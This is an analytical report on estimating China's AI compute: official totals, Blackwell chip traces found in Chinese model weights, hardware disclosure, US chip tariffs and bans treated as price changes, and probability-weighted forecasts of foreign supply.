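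Public figures give total compute without listing the buildings and chips behind it. The Jiangsu government's *Jiangsu’s Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026) gives 284 data centres and 65.51 exaflops of AI compute for the province, equivalent to an average of only about 230 H100s per site. Guizhou, a poorer province with a large data centre industry, reported over 150 exaflops, more than 90% of it for AI, according to Xinhua's *China's "digital valley" reports computing power surge in 2025* (2026). It aims for 190 exaflops in 2026. Officials with a target to meet have a reason to count generously, and outsiders have no list to check either total against.

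People's Daily Online reports that China had built 42 clusters of 10,000 high-performance accelerators by the end of 2025. Together, clusters of that size would hold 420,000 chips, about a tenth of the more than 4 million that ChinaTalk counts in China. The rest must be in bigger or smaller installations, and the official figures don't show which.

Researchers outside China have built their own lists. The best-known early one is in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz, James Sanders, Robi Rahman and Lennart Heim, who collected public information on about 500 systems built between 2019 and 2025. They found that the performance of the leading systems had doubled every nine months. The United States had about 75% of the performance in their dataset and China about 15%. But they estimated that the dataset covered only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so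 those shares describe only publicly reported systems. Chinese owners of restricted chips have good reason not to disclose them, which would make China's true share higher than its share of the dataset.

Epoch AI has since begun to track individual data centres, and ChinaTalk used that work to measure growth in Johor and Batam. For compute abroad, a list of sites is more useful than a national total because researchers can watch a named site grow and look for its tenant. Such a list is less useful inside China, where a building and its power supply may be visible but investors, landlords and local officials are less likely to publish which chips it holds.

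### Traces of Blackwell chips in published models

On 12 November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit Unemployment Labs, published evidence that four Chinese developers had used Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips. He found it in the four developers' published model weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* explains that the method relies on how training begins. Software first fills the weights with random-looking numbers. A starting number, the seed, determines the sequence, and the software divides the work among parallel workers on the chip. The number of workers depends on how many processing units the chip has, so the same sequence lands in different places on different chips. With 48 workers, for example, one of them fills positions 1, 49 and 97, while with 40 it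 fills positions 1, 41 and 81.

Training then changes almost all of these numbers, but a few stay the same, such as the weights for symbols that never appeared in the training text. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and layout for ones that reproduced the unchanged values. He then tested the matches on weights he had left out of the search.

Nvidia's Hopper chips have 132 streaming multiprocessors, while its Blackwell chips have 148 (B200 and B300) or 152 (GB200 and GB300), according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained using*. Six AI models matched a Blackwell layout.

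| Model | Developer | Matching chips | Tested on a real Blackwell chip | AMD chips ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | B200 or B300 | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | GB200 or GB300 | No | No |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | GB200 or GB300 | Yes | No |
| Kimi K3.1-Pro | Moonshot | GB200 or GB300 | No | No |
| MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax | B200 or B300 | No | No |
| Ling-3.1-flash | Ant Group | GB200 or GB300 | No | No |

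The strongest evidence comes from tests on real chips, described in *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), a Russian news report. A B300 exactly reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of V4-Flash's weights. Another 16 rows were very similar, and training had partly changed the other eight. An H100 produced no such matches. For DeepSeek's older V3 model, the H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values and the B300 failed. According to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* (2026), DePue also tried the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it gave the right answer every time.

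The main alternative explanation is that the developers used AMD's MI300X. This chip normally has 304 processing units, but an operator could switch off all except 148 or 152, and DePue confirmed on a real MI300X that this reproduces the Blackwell layouts. He could exclude this explanation for V4-Flash because AMD and Nvidia chips round some results differently. Kasanmascheff reports that the two makes gave different results for 377 of the surviving values, of which 363 matched Nvidia and none matched AMD. This test wasn't possible for the other five models, but DePue thinks AMD is unlikely for them because a whole cluster would have needed the same odd setting. Using MI300X chips wouldn't clear the developers, because the United States also restricts their export to China.

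A developer could also have created the starting values on one machine and trained the model on others. According to DePue's report, as quoted in The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026), the evidence "supports, without proving, the inference that Blackwell also performed the training". Later models can also inherit a trace from earlier ones. Moonshot built K3.1-Pro from K3, so the six models represent at most five separate training runs.

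None of the four developers had commented when these accounts were published. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026) reports that DePue said senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had checked the results, but he didn't name them. A review published two days after the study found that the public code came with data for only five sets of weights, leaving out V4-Pro and K3.1-Pro. No outside group had fully repeated the tests on real chips. The finding for V4-Flash is already strong, since exact matches on hundreds of rows are very unlikely to be chance. Independent replication would add more for models that weren't tested on a real chip.

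### What the traces say about quantity, place and law

The layout of the numbers in a model file depends on the type of chip, not on how many were used. DePue therefore had to estimate the number of chips from each model's size and amount of training data. For V4-Flash he suggests 1,000 to 1,500 Blackwells running for six to eight weeks, but Kasanmascheff reports DePue's full range as 250 to 4,500. For the five largest runs together, the Russian report gives about 12,000 chips, including 4,500 for Kimi K3. According to The Vanguard, the researchers are not confident in these estimates.

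At the B200's conversion rate, 12,000 Blackwells equal about 30,000 H100e, or 1% of ChinaTalk's national total. Even an exact count of the chips behind these models would hardly change that total, but it could matter more for the workload estimate. If Kimi K3 used 4,500 chips for two to three months, it took about 17 to 25 million H100e-hours, six to nine times what DeepSeek reported for V3. The 298 million hours that ChinaTalk allows for all Chinese training in a year would cover only 12 to 18 runs of that size.

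The traces also don't show where a server is, since one smuggled into Inner Mongolia and one rented in Johor would leave the same numbers. Accusations about location have come from other sources. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relays a report that smugglers took Blackwells out of data centres in other countries and shipped them to China for DeepSeek. In July 2026 a White House official, Michael Kratsios, alleged that Moonshot had acquired GB300 servers and had used GB300s in Thailand. The trace in Kimi K3 is consistent with either claim.

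The traces can't settle legal status either, because it depends on location, ownership and date. All six models came out before the November 2026 rule restricted remote access, and Tom's Hardware understood that renting Blackwells abroad was lawful at the time. BIS now argues that some earlier rentals needed a licence, but a model's weights don't show how much of a data centre its developer was using. The older Hopper generation is even harder to judge because, as Financial Express notes, the H800, H100 and H200 leave identical traces. An H800 that Nvidia sold legally in 2023 therefore looks the same as a smuggled H100.

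A sudden ban would show up late in this kind of evidence. A developer that lost its Blackwells in February 2027 could, months later, still release a model it had started on them or build new versions from an old model. So Blackwell traces in a model released in late 2027 wouldn't prove that its developer still had access.

Developers can also remove the traces by overwriting the unused weights. In February 2026 a US official expected DeepSeek to remove signs of American chips from its next model before release, according to The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*. V4-Flash and V4-Pro still contained the traces, but DePue found none in the later V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek could have removed them, or it could have used different software or chips. Now that the method is public, a missing trace will be even weaker evidence of which chips a developer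 used.

### What developers disclose about their hardware

Researchers need such indirect methods because developers often don't say what hardware they trained on. Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, searched for signs of training hardware in the 4,000 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They used software to scan each model's description, code and any linked paper for terms such as CUDA, the name of Nvidia's programming system. More than 40% of the models had no usable sign. Nvidia accounted for 1,581 of the 3,876 models in their results.

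Some of those signs are weak, because a mention of CUDA may only mean that users can run the model on Nvidia chips. The sample also covers models from all countries, weighted towards popular ones, so it doesn't measure what Chinese developers use. Among notable developers, Ríos and colleagues found that only Zhipu named Huawei's Ascend in its training documents. News reports say that DeepSeek trained V4 on a mix of Nvidia and Huawei chips, but DeepSeek's own documents don't mention Ascend training. If the reports are right, the Blackwell traces in V4 reveal only part of the hardware used to train it.

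Developers that disclose which chips they use are probably not typical. A Chinese company can advertise that it trains on domestic chips but risks an investigation if it admits to using restricted Nvidia chips. Job adverts show the same pattern. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026) describes one in which Zhipu boasts that it trained an image model entirely on domestic chips. The adverts show which chips developers work with but not how many they have. Epoch AI's best guess is that Chinese developers often use domestic chips for inference but rarely for pre-training large models, the first and usually longest stage of training. If so, adding Huawei's chips to Nvidia's overstates the compute Chinese developers use to train their largest models.

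## Tariffs, exchange rates and bans as changes in price

Chip counts based on revenue, customs values or smuggling proceeds all divide an amount of money by a price per chip. Tariffs, exchange rates and bans can each change what a Chinese buyer pays for the same chip. A tariff, which is a tax on imports, raises the price unless the seller absorbs it. If the yuan rises against the dollar, a chip priced in dollars becomes cheaper in yuan. A ban ends legal sales, so buyers who still want the chip have to buy from unofficial sellers, who charge more.

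### One chip under three shocks

One formula covers tariffs and exchange rates:

price in yuan = price in dollars × yuan per dollar × (1 + tariff rate × share passed on)

The share passed on is the part of the tariff that the seller adds to the customer's bill. A ban has no rate of its own, but an estimator can calculate its tariff equivalent, the tariff that would have raised the price by the same amount:

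tariff equivalent = (unofficial price ÷ maker's price) − 1

The table applies both to an illustrative chip that costs $25,000.

| Case | Price in yuan | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 7.3 yuan to the dollar, no tariff | 182,500 | |
| Stronger yuan (6.9), no tariff | 172,500 | −5% |
| 25% tariff at 7.3 | 228,125 | +25% |
| 25% tariff at 6.9 | 215,625 | +18% |
| Ban, unofficial price 1.5 times the maker's, at 7.3 | 273,750 | +50% |
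| Ban, unofficial price twice the maker's, at 7.3 | 365,000 | +100% |

The figures assume that the maker keeps its dollar price fixed, that the tariff applies to the whole $25,000 and that the buyer bears all of it. They leave out Chinese taxes, shipping and testing. The exchange rates are those Epoch AI used for 2024 and 2025, not forecasts.

The stronger yuan offsets a little over a quarter of the tariff. The yuan would have to rise to 5.84 to the dollar to offset all of it.

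A ban differs from a tariff more than the table shows. A buyer who pays a tariff can order as many chips as the maker will supply, but the vendors who spoke to reporters described unofficial orders of a few hundred to a few thousand. A company that needs 100,000 chips in one place may not find them at any price, so the tariff equivalent understates a ban's effect on the largest buyers.

### The 25% charge on the H200

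*Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), President Trump's proclamation of 14 January 2026 in the Federal Register, imposed a 25% duty from the next day on certain chips from any country. The duty applies only to chips in one of two narrow bands. One covers a TPP of 14,000 to 17,500 with a memory bandwidth of 4,500 to 5,000 GB/s, which includes the H200. The other covers a TPP of 20,800 to 21,100 with 5,800 to 6,200 GB/s, which includes AMD's MI325X. The H100 has the same TPP as the H200 but too little memory bandwidth to fall in the band, and Blackwell chips have too high a TPP for either band.

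The importer pays the duty on H200s bound for China when the chips enter the United States for testing. Companies that re-export goods can often reclaim the import duty, a refund known as drawback, but the proclamation excludes this duty from drawback. Without that exclusion, the government might have had to return most of the money when the chips left for China.

Collecting the money on entry may also avoid a constitutional problem. Trump first said he would allow H200 sales in exchange for a cut of the revenue. The Korea Herald's *Trump imposes 25% tariff on imports of some AI chips* reports that legal experts questioned whether taking that cut would violate the Constitution's ban on taxing exports.

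Outsiders can't tell who bears the duty, because Nvidia gave no unit price with its China sales for the October quarter. Nvidia could add the whole duty to the Chinese customer's bill, as the table assumes, or absorb it and keep $18,750 of each $25,000. The duty may also be less than 25% of the sale price, because customs officers apply the rate to the value of the goods on import, which could be lower. At a gross margin of 75%, roughly what Epoch AI assumes for Nvidia's chips, a $25,000 chip costs about $6,250 to make. If the duty applied to that cost, it would be about $1,560, or 6% of the sale price.

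The duty applies whether or not Beijing lets the chips in. If the roughly 600,000 H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong all went through the United States and were each valued at $25,000, importers have paid $3.75 billion in duty on chips that Chinese data centres can't yet use.

### Tariffs on chips for American data centres

The duty hardly affects American buyers. The proclamation exempts chips for American data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI, and chips for repairs, research, start-ups, consumer products, civil industry and the public sector. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* that $143.2 billion of computer processing units entered the country in the first half of 2026 with little or no duty paid.

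Hsiao credits the data centre exemption, but the tariff's narrow bands probably matter more. Blackwell chips, which made up most of Nvidia's sales by late 2025, fall outside those bands and would owe nothing even if the exemption ended. To tax them, the government would have to both cover more chips and remove the exemption.

The proclamation on semiconductor tariffs describes a second phase, with broader tariffs after trade negotiations end and lower rates for companies that invest in American production. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick repeated the plan in September, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*. The Commerce Department's report on data centre chips, which is meant to help the president decide whether to change the duty, was due on 1 July. The department had not published it by late August, according to *What the US semiconductor tariff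 does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026). In late October the exemption was still under review.

A separate set of tariffs, proposed on 25 November, covers 14 economies that the administration accuses of excess manufacturing capacity. Servers, chips and most chipmaking equipment are exempt, although technology imports from China could face up to 10% more, according to Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here's what isn't*. The administration must announce its final decision by 11 March 2027.

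Most advanced chips come from Taiwan, and the duty on them depends on which tariff applies. The existing 25% duty covers every country, so it applies in full to an H200 made by TSMC. For the broader tariff, Taiwan negotiated preferential treatment in January by agreeing to $250 billion of investment in the United States (Foley Hoag, *Trump Administration Adopts A Dual-Track Approach To Restore U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership*, 2026). Taiwan's government says it secured a zero rate within a quota and at most 15% above it, with no other duties added, according to UDN's *半導體業闖過頭關 備戰232條款*, a Taiwanese report of late November. Washington had not yet announced the rates for the broader tariff. At 15%, the illustrative chip would cost an American buyer $28,750.

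Chips shipped directly from Taiwan to Malaysia are not subject to American tariffs. A broad tariff would therefore make computing capacity in the United States more expensive than the same capacity in Southeast Asia, unless the data centre exemption remained in place.

### What unofficial sellers charge

The range of 1.5 to 2 times the maker's price comes from Epoch AI's smuggling study, which gives resale values for three cases. Dividing each value by the number of chips gives the following prices per chip.

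| Case | Maker's price per chip | Resale price per chip | Tariff equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2,000 chips | $25,000 | $51,500 | 106% |
| 2,400 chips | not given | $50,000 | |
| 4,800 chips | $37,500 | $47,900 | 28% |

The resale prices are similar, and the two tariff equivalents are far apart only because the makers' prices differ. The $25,000 is about what Nvidia charges for a bare H100, while $37,500 is closer to a chip's share of the price of a complete server. Smugglers mostly move complete servers, and public listings for H100 servers come to about $35,000 a chip. At that price, the tariff equivalent is about 40% in all three cases, below Epoch AI's range. Three deals can't establish a market price, but they show that comparing the price of a smuggled server with the price of a bare chip exaggerates the effect of a ban.

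Prices for the H800 varied even more. One article reported "street" prices of $35,000 to $69,000. Epoch AI considers the upper end unrepresentative and assumes that Nvidia itself received $25,000 to $35,000.

### How buyers respond to higher prices

When a seller has more orders than chips, a moderate price rise may not reduce sales, because others in the queue replace customers who drop out. This is probably true of the H200. If Chinese companies paid about $50,000 each for smuggled chips, many should still want a legal one at $31,250. The chips stuck in Hong Kong support this, because importers brought them that far despite the duty, and it was Beijing's refusal that stopped them there.

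The October 2023 rule is a rough test of treating a ban as a price increase. It left Chinese customers with the H20, which cost about $12,200 for 0.15 H100e, or about $81,000 per H100e. The A800s and H800s they had been buying cost about $32,000 per H100e at Epoch AI's prices. The rule therefore raised the price about as much as a 150% tariff would have, yet monthly legal purchases of compute barely fell.

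Two other changes may explain why buyers appeared nearly indifferent to price. Demand for AI compute was growing quickly everywhere, so purchases might have risen several times over without the rule. The H20 also cost about $3 per GB/s of memory bandwidth, against about $9 for an H800, so a company that mainly wanted chips for inference was getting a better deal than before.

The estimates for the United States come from a model. *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026), by CCIA, a technology industry association that opposes the tariffs, calculates that a 25% tariff on chips and servers would amount to a 15.6% tax on data centre construction and put $900 billion of investment planned for 2027 to 2031 at risk. The association's June estimate for the same tariff rate was about $450 billion, and the figure rose mainly because companies planned to spend more. According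 to Stan, the $450 billion included projects that companies would delay or build abroad. Moving a project abroad changes each country's share of the world's compute but leaves the total about the same.

### Errors in the chip counts

A tariff can inflate a chip count based on revenue. If Nvidia pays the duty and recovers it through a higher price, its reported revenue includes the duty, and dividing that revenue by the pre-tariff price overcounts chips by up to 25%. For example, dividing the $2.4 billion that Financial Express reported for Nvidia's China sales in the October quarter by $25,000 to $32,000 gave 75,000 to 96,000 H200s. If those prices exclude a 25% duty that Nvidia passed on in full, customers paid $31,250 to $40,000 per chip, and the count falls to between 60,000 and 77,000. If the customer or a distributor imported the chips and paid the duty separately, Nvidia's revenue would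 not include it and the original range would stand.

Customs records might settle this. The 25% duty has its own heading in the US tariff schedule, and because of the exemptions, few American buyers other than smaller data centres owe it. If the government published receipts under that heading, researchers could estimate how many H200s and MI325Xs had passed through the US on their way to China. Each $1 billion of duty would imply $4 billion of chips, or 160,000 chips at a declared value of $25,000 each. This estimate would be far too low if importers declared a value closer to the cost of production.

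Customs values are a poor guide to quantity without a price. According to CCIA, the number of digital processing units that the United States imported from Mexico fell by 9% between 2019 and 2025, while their average value rose to about 3.5 times its 2019 level. Their total value therefore roughly tripled. CCIA concludes that servers became more expensive, but a machine imported in 2025 may also contain many more AI chips than one from 2019, so neither the value nor the number of machines shows how much compute arrived.

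Exchange rates cause smaller errors, which affect Chinese companies' accounts most. Cambricon's average price for a Siyuan 590 rose 26% in yuan in 2025 but 33% in dollars, because Epoch AI converts the 2024 price at 7.3 yuan to the dollar (about $6,380) and the 2025 price at 6.9 (about $8,510). At a constant 7.3, the 2025 price would have been about $8,050, so more than a fifth of the increase in dollars came from the currency.

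Epoch AI's count of Cambricon chips avoids this error because it starts from the units the company disclosed. For a company that publishes only revenue, the error would affect the chip count. Cambricon's 2025 cloud chip revenue of 6.48 billion yuan is $939 million at 6.9 yuan to the dollar. Dividing that by $8,050, the price converted at the old rate, gives almost 117,000 chips instead of 110,000. Keeping revenue and price in yuan, or converting both at the same rate, avoids the error.

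Exchange rates affect rented compute differently if Chinese companies pay for it in dollars. A stronger yuan lowers the yuan cost of every remaining payment, but not the cost of chips a company has already bought. Tencent's $1.2 billion deal for B200s in Japan would cost 8.76 billion yuan at 7.3 yuan to the dollar and 8.28 billion at 6.9, for the same 15,000 chips.

Bans make this method least reliable, because buyers in the banned market no longer pay the official price. Epoch AI counts the $1 billion of chips reportedly smuggled during the H20 ban as about 24,000 chips, or nearly $42,000 each. It assumes that 55% were B200s. If the rest were Hopper chips, the maker's prices would average about $32,000, which implies a mark-up of only about 30%. At Epoch AI's own range of 1.5 to 2 times the maker's price, $1 billion would buy about 16,000 to 21,000 chips, and the compute would fall from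 44,000 H100e to between 29,000 and 38,000.

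## Whether to count foreign supply as stable or contingent

ChinaTalk's total for the end of 2025 gives the same weight to a Huawei chip in Beijing and an Nvidia chip that ByteDance rents in Johor. That is reasonable for counting what Chinese companies could use on that date, but it doesn't show how much they would still have after a sudden ban, which depends on how they get access to the chips.

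| Channel | H100e | 90% range | What a sudden ban would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Existing chips stay, new imports stop |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | Existing chips stay, some smuggling continues |
| Domestic production | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | Existing chips stay, production continues |
| Rented compute | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | Access can end at once |
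| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | About 1.8 million remains |

A ban on chip shipments slows the growth of China's compute but doesn't remove chips already in Chinese data centres. Operators of rented compute, however, can cut off a customer at any time. If they all did so, China would immediately lose 36% of its compute, and its share of the world's 20 million H100e would fall from 14% to 9%. This is the extreme case, since the November 2026 rule gave existing services 90 days to get a licence and exempted recommender systems.

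The remaining 1.8 million H100e would also shrink over time. ChinaTalk doesn't deduct burnt-out chips, and it notes that Nvidia wouldn't service large clusters of smuggled chips. Other engineers may be able to repair them, but under a ban nobody could legally import a replacement for a failed H100.

ChinaTalk's range for the total, 1.8 million to 4.8 million, is probably too wide because its ends are the sums of the four lower bounds and the four upper bounds. That would be a 90% range only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction. If the errors were unrelated, the range would be roughly 2.2 to 4 million. Some errors may offset each other, because a chip that analysts wrongly count as smuggled into China may be in Malaysia, where a Chinese company rents it.

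### Three ways to count

Some analysts extend the trend, assuming that every channel will keep delivering. Others count only the chips that Chinese companies own in China or that Chinese factories make. Analysts can also multiply each channel's supply by the chance that it will be available.

The Institute for Progress extends the trend. It expects China to get a third of its compute from rentals and another 7% from smuggling at the end of 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. Extending the trend suits the institute's purpose of arguing for limits on cloud access, because a legislator deciding whether to restrict rentals needs to know how much Chinese companies would rent without the restriction. Allowing for a 50% chance of a complete ban on rentals would have halved the rental estimate.

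This method also has some evidence behind it. China's monthly legal purchases barely fell after the October 2023 rule, and ChinaTalk's estimates of the country's total more than doubled between April and November 2026. But such a forecast holds only while the rules stay the same, and readers easily forget that condition. After the November rule, the institute's rental figure is better read as an estimate of what the rule could prevent.

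Nvidia uses the most cautious method for its own sales. Its forecast of $130 billion in revenue for the quarter ending in January 2027 assumes no data centre compute revenue from China, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026). Epoch AI's main projection for Huawei similarly leaves out smuggled and stockpiled memory, and Grunewald leaves rented chips out of his forecast of what China will acquire because renters don't own the chips.

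The best argument for counting only owned compute is that a planner who relies on foreign compute and loses it has to cancel projects, while one who ignores it only ends up with a surplus. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a similar loss involving AI models rather than chips. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, and companies and governments in allied countries lost access without warning.

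Counting only owned compute leaves out the work Chinese companies have already done on foreign chips. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres. A ban can end their access to those data centres, but they keep the models, so even a few months of access can have a lasting result. Chips that Chinese companies own or make aren't fully secure either. Epoch AI estimates that 43% of the compute Huawei produces in 2026 depends on foreign memory.

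ChinaTalk came close to the probability method in November, when its model of the new rule combined the share of rentals that the rule covers with the shares that might continue legally or illegally. A general version for a country's total is

expected compute = owned stock × (1 − wear) + the sum, over all channels, of quantity × chance that the channel is open × chance of arrival

Wear is the share of owned chips that fail or are retired during the period. A channel is open if the exporting government allows the trade or, for smuggling, fails to stop it. The chance of arrival covers everything after that, including import approval, seizures and delays.

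The argument for weighting supply by probability is that the other methods also rely on probabilities but don't state them. Extending the trend assumes every channel has a 100% chance of staying open, and counting only owned compute assumes foreign channels have a 0% chance. Stating the probabilities lets other people dispute them.

An estimate of chip sales to China needs a separate probability for each government's approval, because either the United States or China can block them. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reported in May that no H200s had reached China, although Nvidia had licences and orders. The United States required Chinese buyers to use the chips only inside China, while Beijing had told its technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their operations abroad, so no buyer could comply with both.

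### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster in early 2026 wanted to estimate how much compute Chinese companies would have at the end of the year. The figure of one million H200s comes from the Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), which estimated how many the January rule could allow. The quantities for Huawei's production and smuggling repeat the 2025 estimates, and rentals stay at their level at the end of 2025. The figure for wear and all the probabilities are illustrative.

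| Part of the supply | Quantity (H100e) | Chance open | Chance of arrival | Expected (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owned stock, less 5% wear | 1,816,000 | | | 1,725,000 |
| H200 imports | 1,000,000 | 75% | 40% | 300,000 |
| Huawei's production | 530,000 | 100% | 90% | 477,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 312,000 | 90% | 80% | 225,000 |
| Rented compute | 1,026,000 | 70% | 100% | 718,000 |
| Total | | | | about 3.4 million |

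With the same quantities, extending the trend without deducting wear gives about 4.7 million H100e, while counting only owned and Chinese-made chips gives about 2.3 million. The choice of method alone therefore changes the estimate by a factor of about two.

Between the first broad controls in October 2022 and the end of 2025, Chinese customers could legally buy Nvidia's data centre chips in quantity in about 30 of 39 months, or 77%, which is close to the 75% chance in the table. The 40% chance of arrival has less historical support, because Beijing started to discourage purchases only in mid-2025.

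An expected value can mislead when a supply channel tends to be either open or shut. The table's figure of 300,000 H200s is an average of outcomes such as a million chips and almost none, and may be the least likely result. Anyone planning for a particular year would also need the totals with each channel open and closed.

### Why the chances are linked

The example treats the channels as separate, but the same officials in Washington decide on H200 licences and on rented compute, so both could close for the same reason. If the two decisions were unrelated, the chance that both channels closed would be 25% × 30%, or 7.5%. If the same political change drove both, it could be as high as 25%. In a year when both closed, Chinese companies would have about 2.4 million H100e. The expected total would be 3.4 million either way, because it is the sum of the expected supply from each source, whether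 or not the closures are linked.

Closing one channel also raises demand in the others. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that as BIS tightened its rules, demand for the chips fell in China and rose in neighbouring countries whose data centres could serve Chinese customers. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became four of the ten largest importers. Earlier bans therefore probably led to much of the million H100e that Chinese companies rented by the end of 2025. An analyst who subtracts the banned chips but leaves rentals unchanged will overstate the effect of a ban.

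This pressure seems to have raised prices for unofficial chips. In the Reuters report on the chips in Hong Kong, also carried by CNA, one person said that sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for an eight-chip H200 server by the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier. That is over $110,000 a chip, compared with about $27,000 for the licensed H200s that Chinese companies ordered in bulk. Buyers who couldn't get their chips out of Hong Kong were probably competing for the few on the mainland. This is one person's account of asking prices, but it is consistent with a blocked legal channel pushing customers towards smugglers.

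In the worked example, if Washington closed both the H200 and rental channels and smuggling doubled in response, smugglers would deliver another 225,000 H100e, replacing a little over a fifth of the expected compute that the closures removed. The true figure could be higher or lower, because large clusters are harder to smuggle than to rent.

China's legal supply also depends on American demand, not only on foreign policy, because the January rule requires exporters to certify that sales to China won't delay American customers. The Institute for Progress estimated that every 100,000 H200s made for China could delay about 75,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s, because both chips use the same type of memory, which was sold out. On that reasoning, American officials should refuse licences for newly made H200s when chips are scarce in the United States and could approve them more easily when chips aren't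 scarce.

These chances can change within days. Between 12 and 24 November 2026, Jensen Huang, who had argued for sales to China, resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, BIS issued its rule on rented compute, and Nvidia stopped its H200 shipments to China. Trump then lobbied for Huang's return, and The Straits Times reported that Huang was coming back. On 24 November China also extended its pause on export curbs for gallium, germanium and antimony, which made retaliation look less likely for the time being. A forecaster who put the chance of H200 sales at 75% on 1 November would have had good reason to lower it on the 17th and raise it a little a week later. An estimate that uses such chances should therefore give a date for them as well as for the chip count.

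### Forecasts for 2026 and what arrived

The H200 is the clearest test of these methods because forecasters published figures before the outcome and there are several later counts to compare them with. The table follows the chips from order to delivery. The licences also cover some AMD chips, and the last row is the earlier estimate based on Nvidia's revenue.

| Stage | Chips |
|---|---|
| Chinese orders, January 2026 | more than 2 million |
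| Most that the US rule could allow | 787,000 to 1 million |
| Nvidia's possible stock of H200s, March | about 950,000 |
| Approved by the US government, December to May | nearly 900,000 |
| Reportedly in Hong Kong, early November | about 600,000 |
| Implied by Nvidia's China sales, quarter to October | 75,000 to 96,000 |

The first three figures come from the Institute for Progress. The number of approvals comes from data that a House of Representatives committee released in November, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*.

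Testimony from July makes the gap between the last two rows harder to explain. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). US rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so nearly all of the 600,000 chips must have reached Hong Kong in the following four months, and Nvidia can't have recorded most of those sales in earlier quarters. Either Nvidia still owned many of the chips in Hong Kong, or the reported number is too high.

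The Institute for Progress published its figure of one million chips as a ceiling. It was a good estimate of what the US government would allow, since the government approved nearly that many within six months. But fewer than a tenth of those seem to have reached users in mainland China, so anyone who used the ceiling as a forecast would have overestimated supply by a factor of ten or more.

Grunewald forecast that China would acquire compute equal to 320,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, with a 90% interval of 150,000 to 600,000. If a B300 counts for about 2.5 H100e, as a B200 does, his central figure is about 800,000 H100e.

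| Source of compute | Grunewald's share | H100e | Later evidence (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed H200s | about 60% | about 480,000 | probably under 100,000 |
| Huawei chips made in China | about 25% | about 200,000 | 880,000 (Epoch AI's estimate) |
| Smuggled chips and Huawei chips illegally made abroad | about 15% | about 120,000 | no estimate for 2026 |

He overestimated one source by about 400,000 H100e and, if Epoch AI is right, underestimated the other by more. The two errors nearly offset each other, so the forecast isn't reliable just because a total of about a million is well inside his interval. He expected a shortage of high-bandwidth memory to limit Huawei, but 379,000 H100e of Epoch AI's higher figure comes from the 950PR, which doesn't need that memory. A million H100e of mostly Huawei chips is also less useful for training than the same amount of compute in H200s.

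The Institute for Progress made a similar assumption about Chinese production. It wrote that a million H200s would give Chinese developers about four times as much compute as China could make in 2026, which implies domestic production of about 250,000 H100e. If both forecasters assumed that Huawei couldn't replace the missing imports, they were more pessimistic about owned supply than the later evidence justifies.

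In December 2025, TrendForce expected Chinese suppliers to win about half of China's high-end AI chip market in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. By August 2026, it expected them to win nearly 90% and called H200 shipments "highly uncertain". If both forecasts assumed the same sales by Chinese companies, the imports TrendForce expected fell by almost nine tenths. That was close to what happened, though by then Nvidia had been waiting on Beijing for months.

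Nvidia's assumption of no sales came closer to the outcome than any of the positive forecasts. Early in the year it had told investors that it was "effectively foreclosed" from China's data centre market, and its $2.4 billion in sales there in the October quarter was about 2% of its reported total of $115.8 billion. Leaving China out makes little difference to Nvidia's forecasts, because the 3% margin either way on its forecast for the next quarter is $3.9 billion, more than all its China sales in the October quarter. But the same assumption in an estimate of China's compute could leave out 600,000 chips that need only an import permit to reach Shenzhen.

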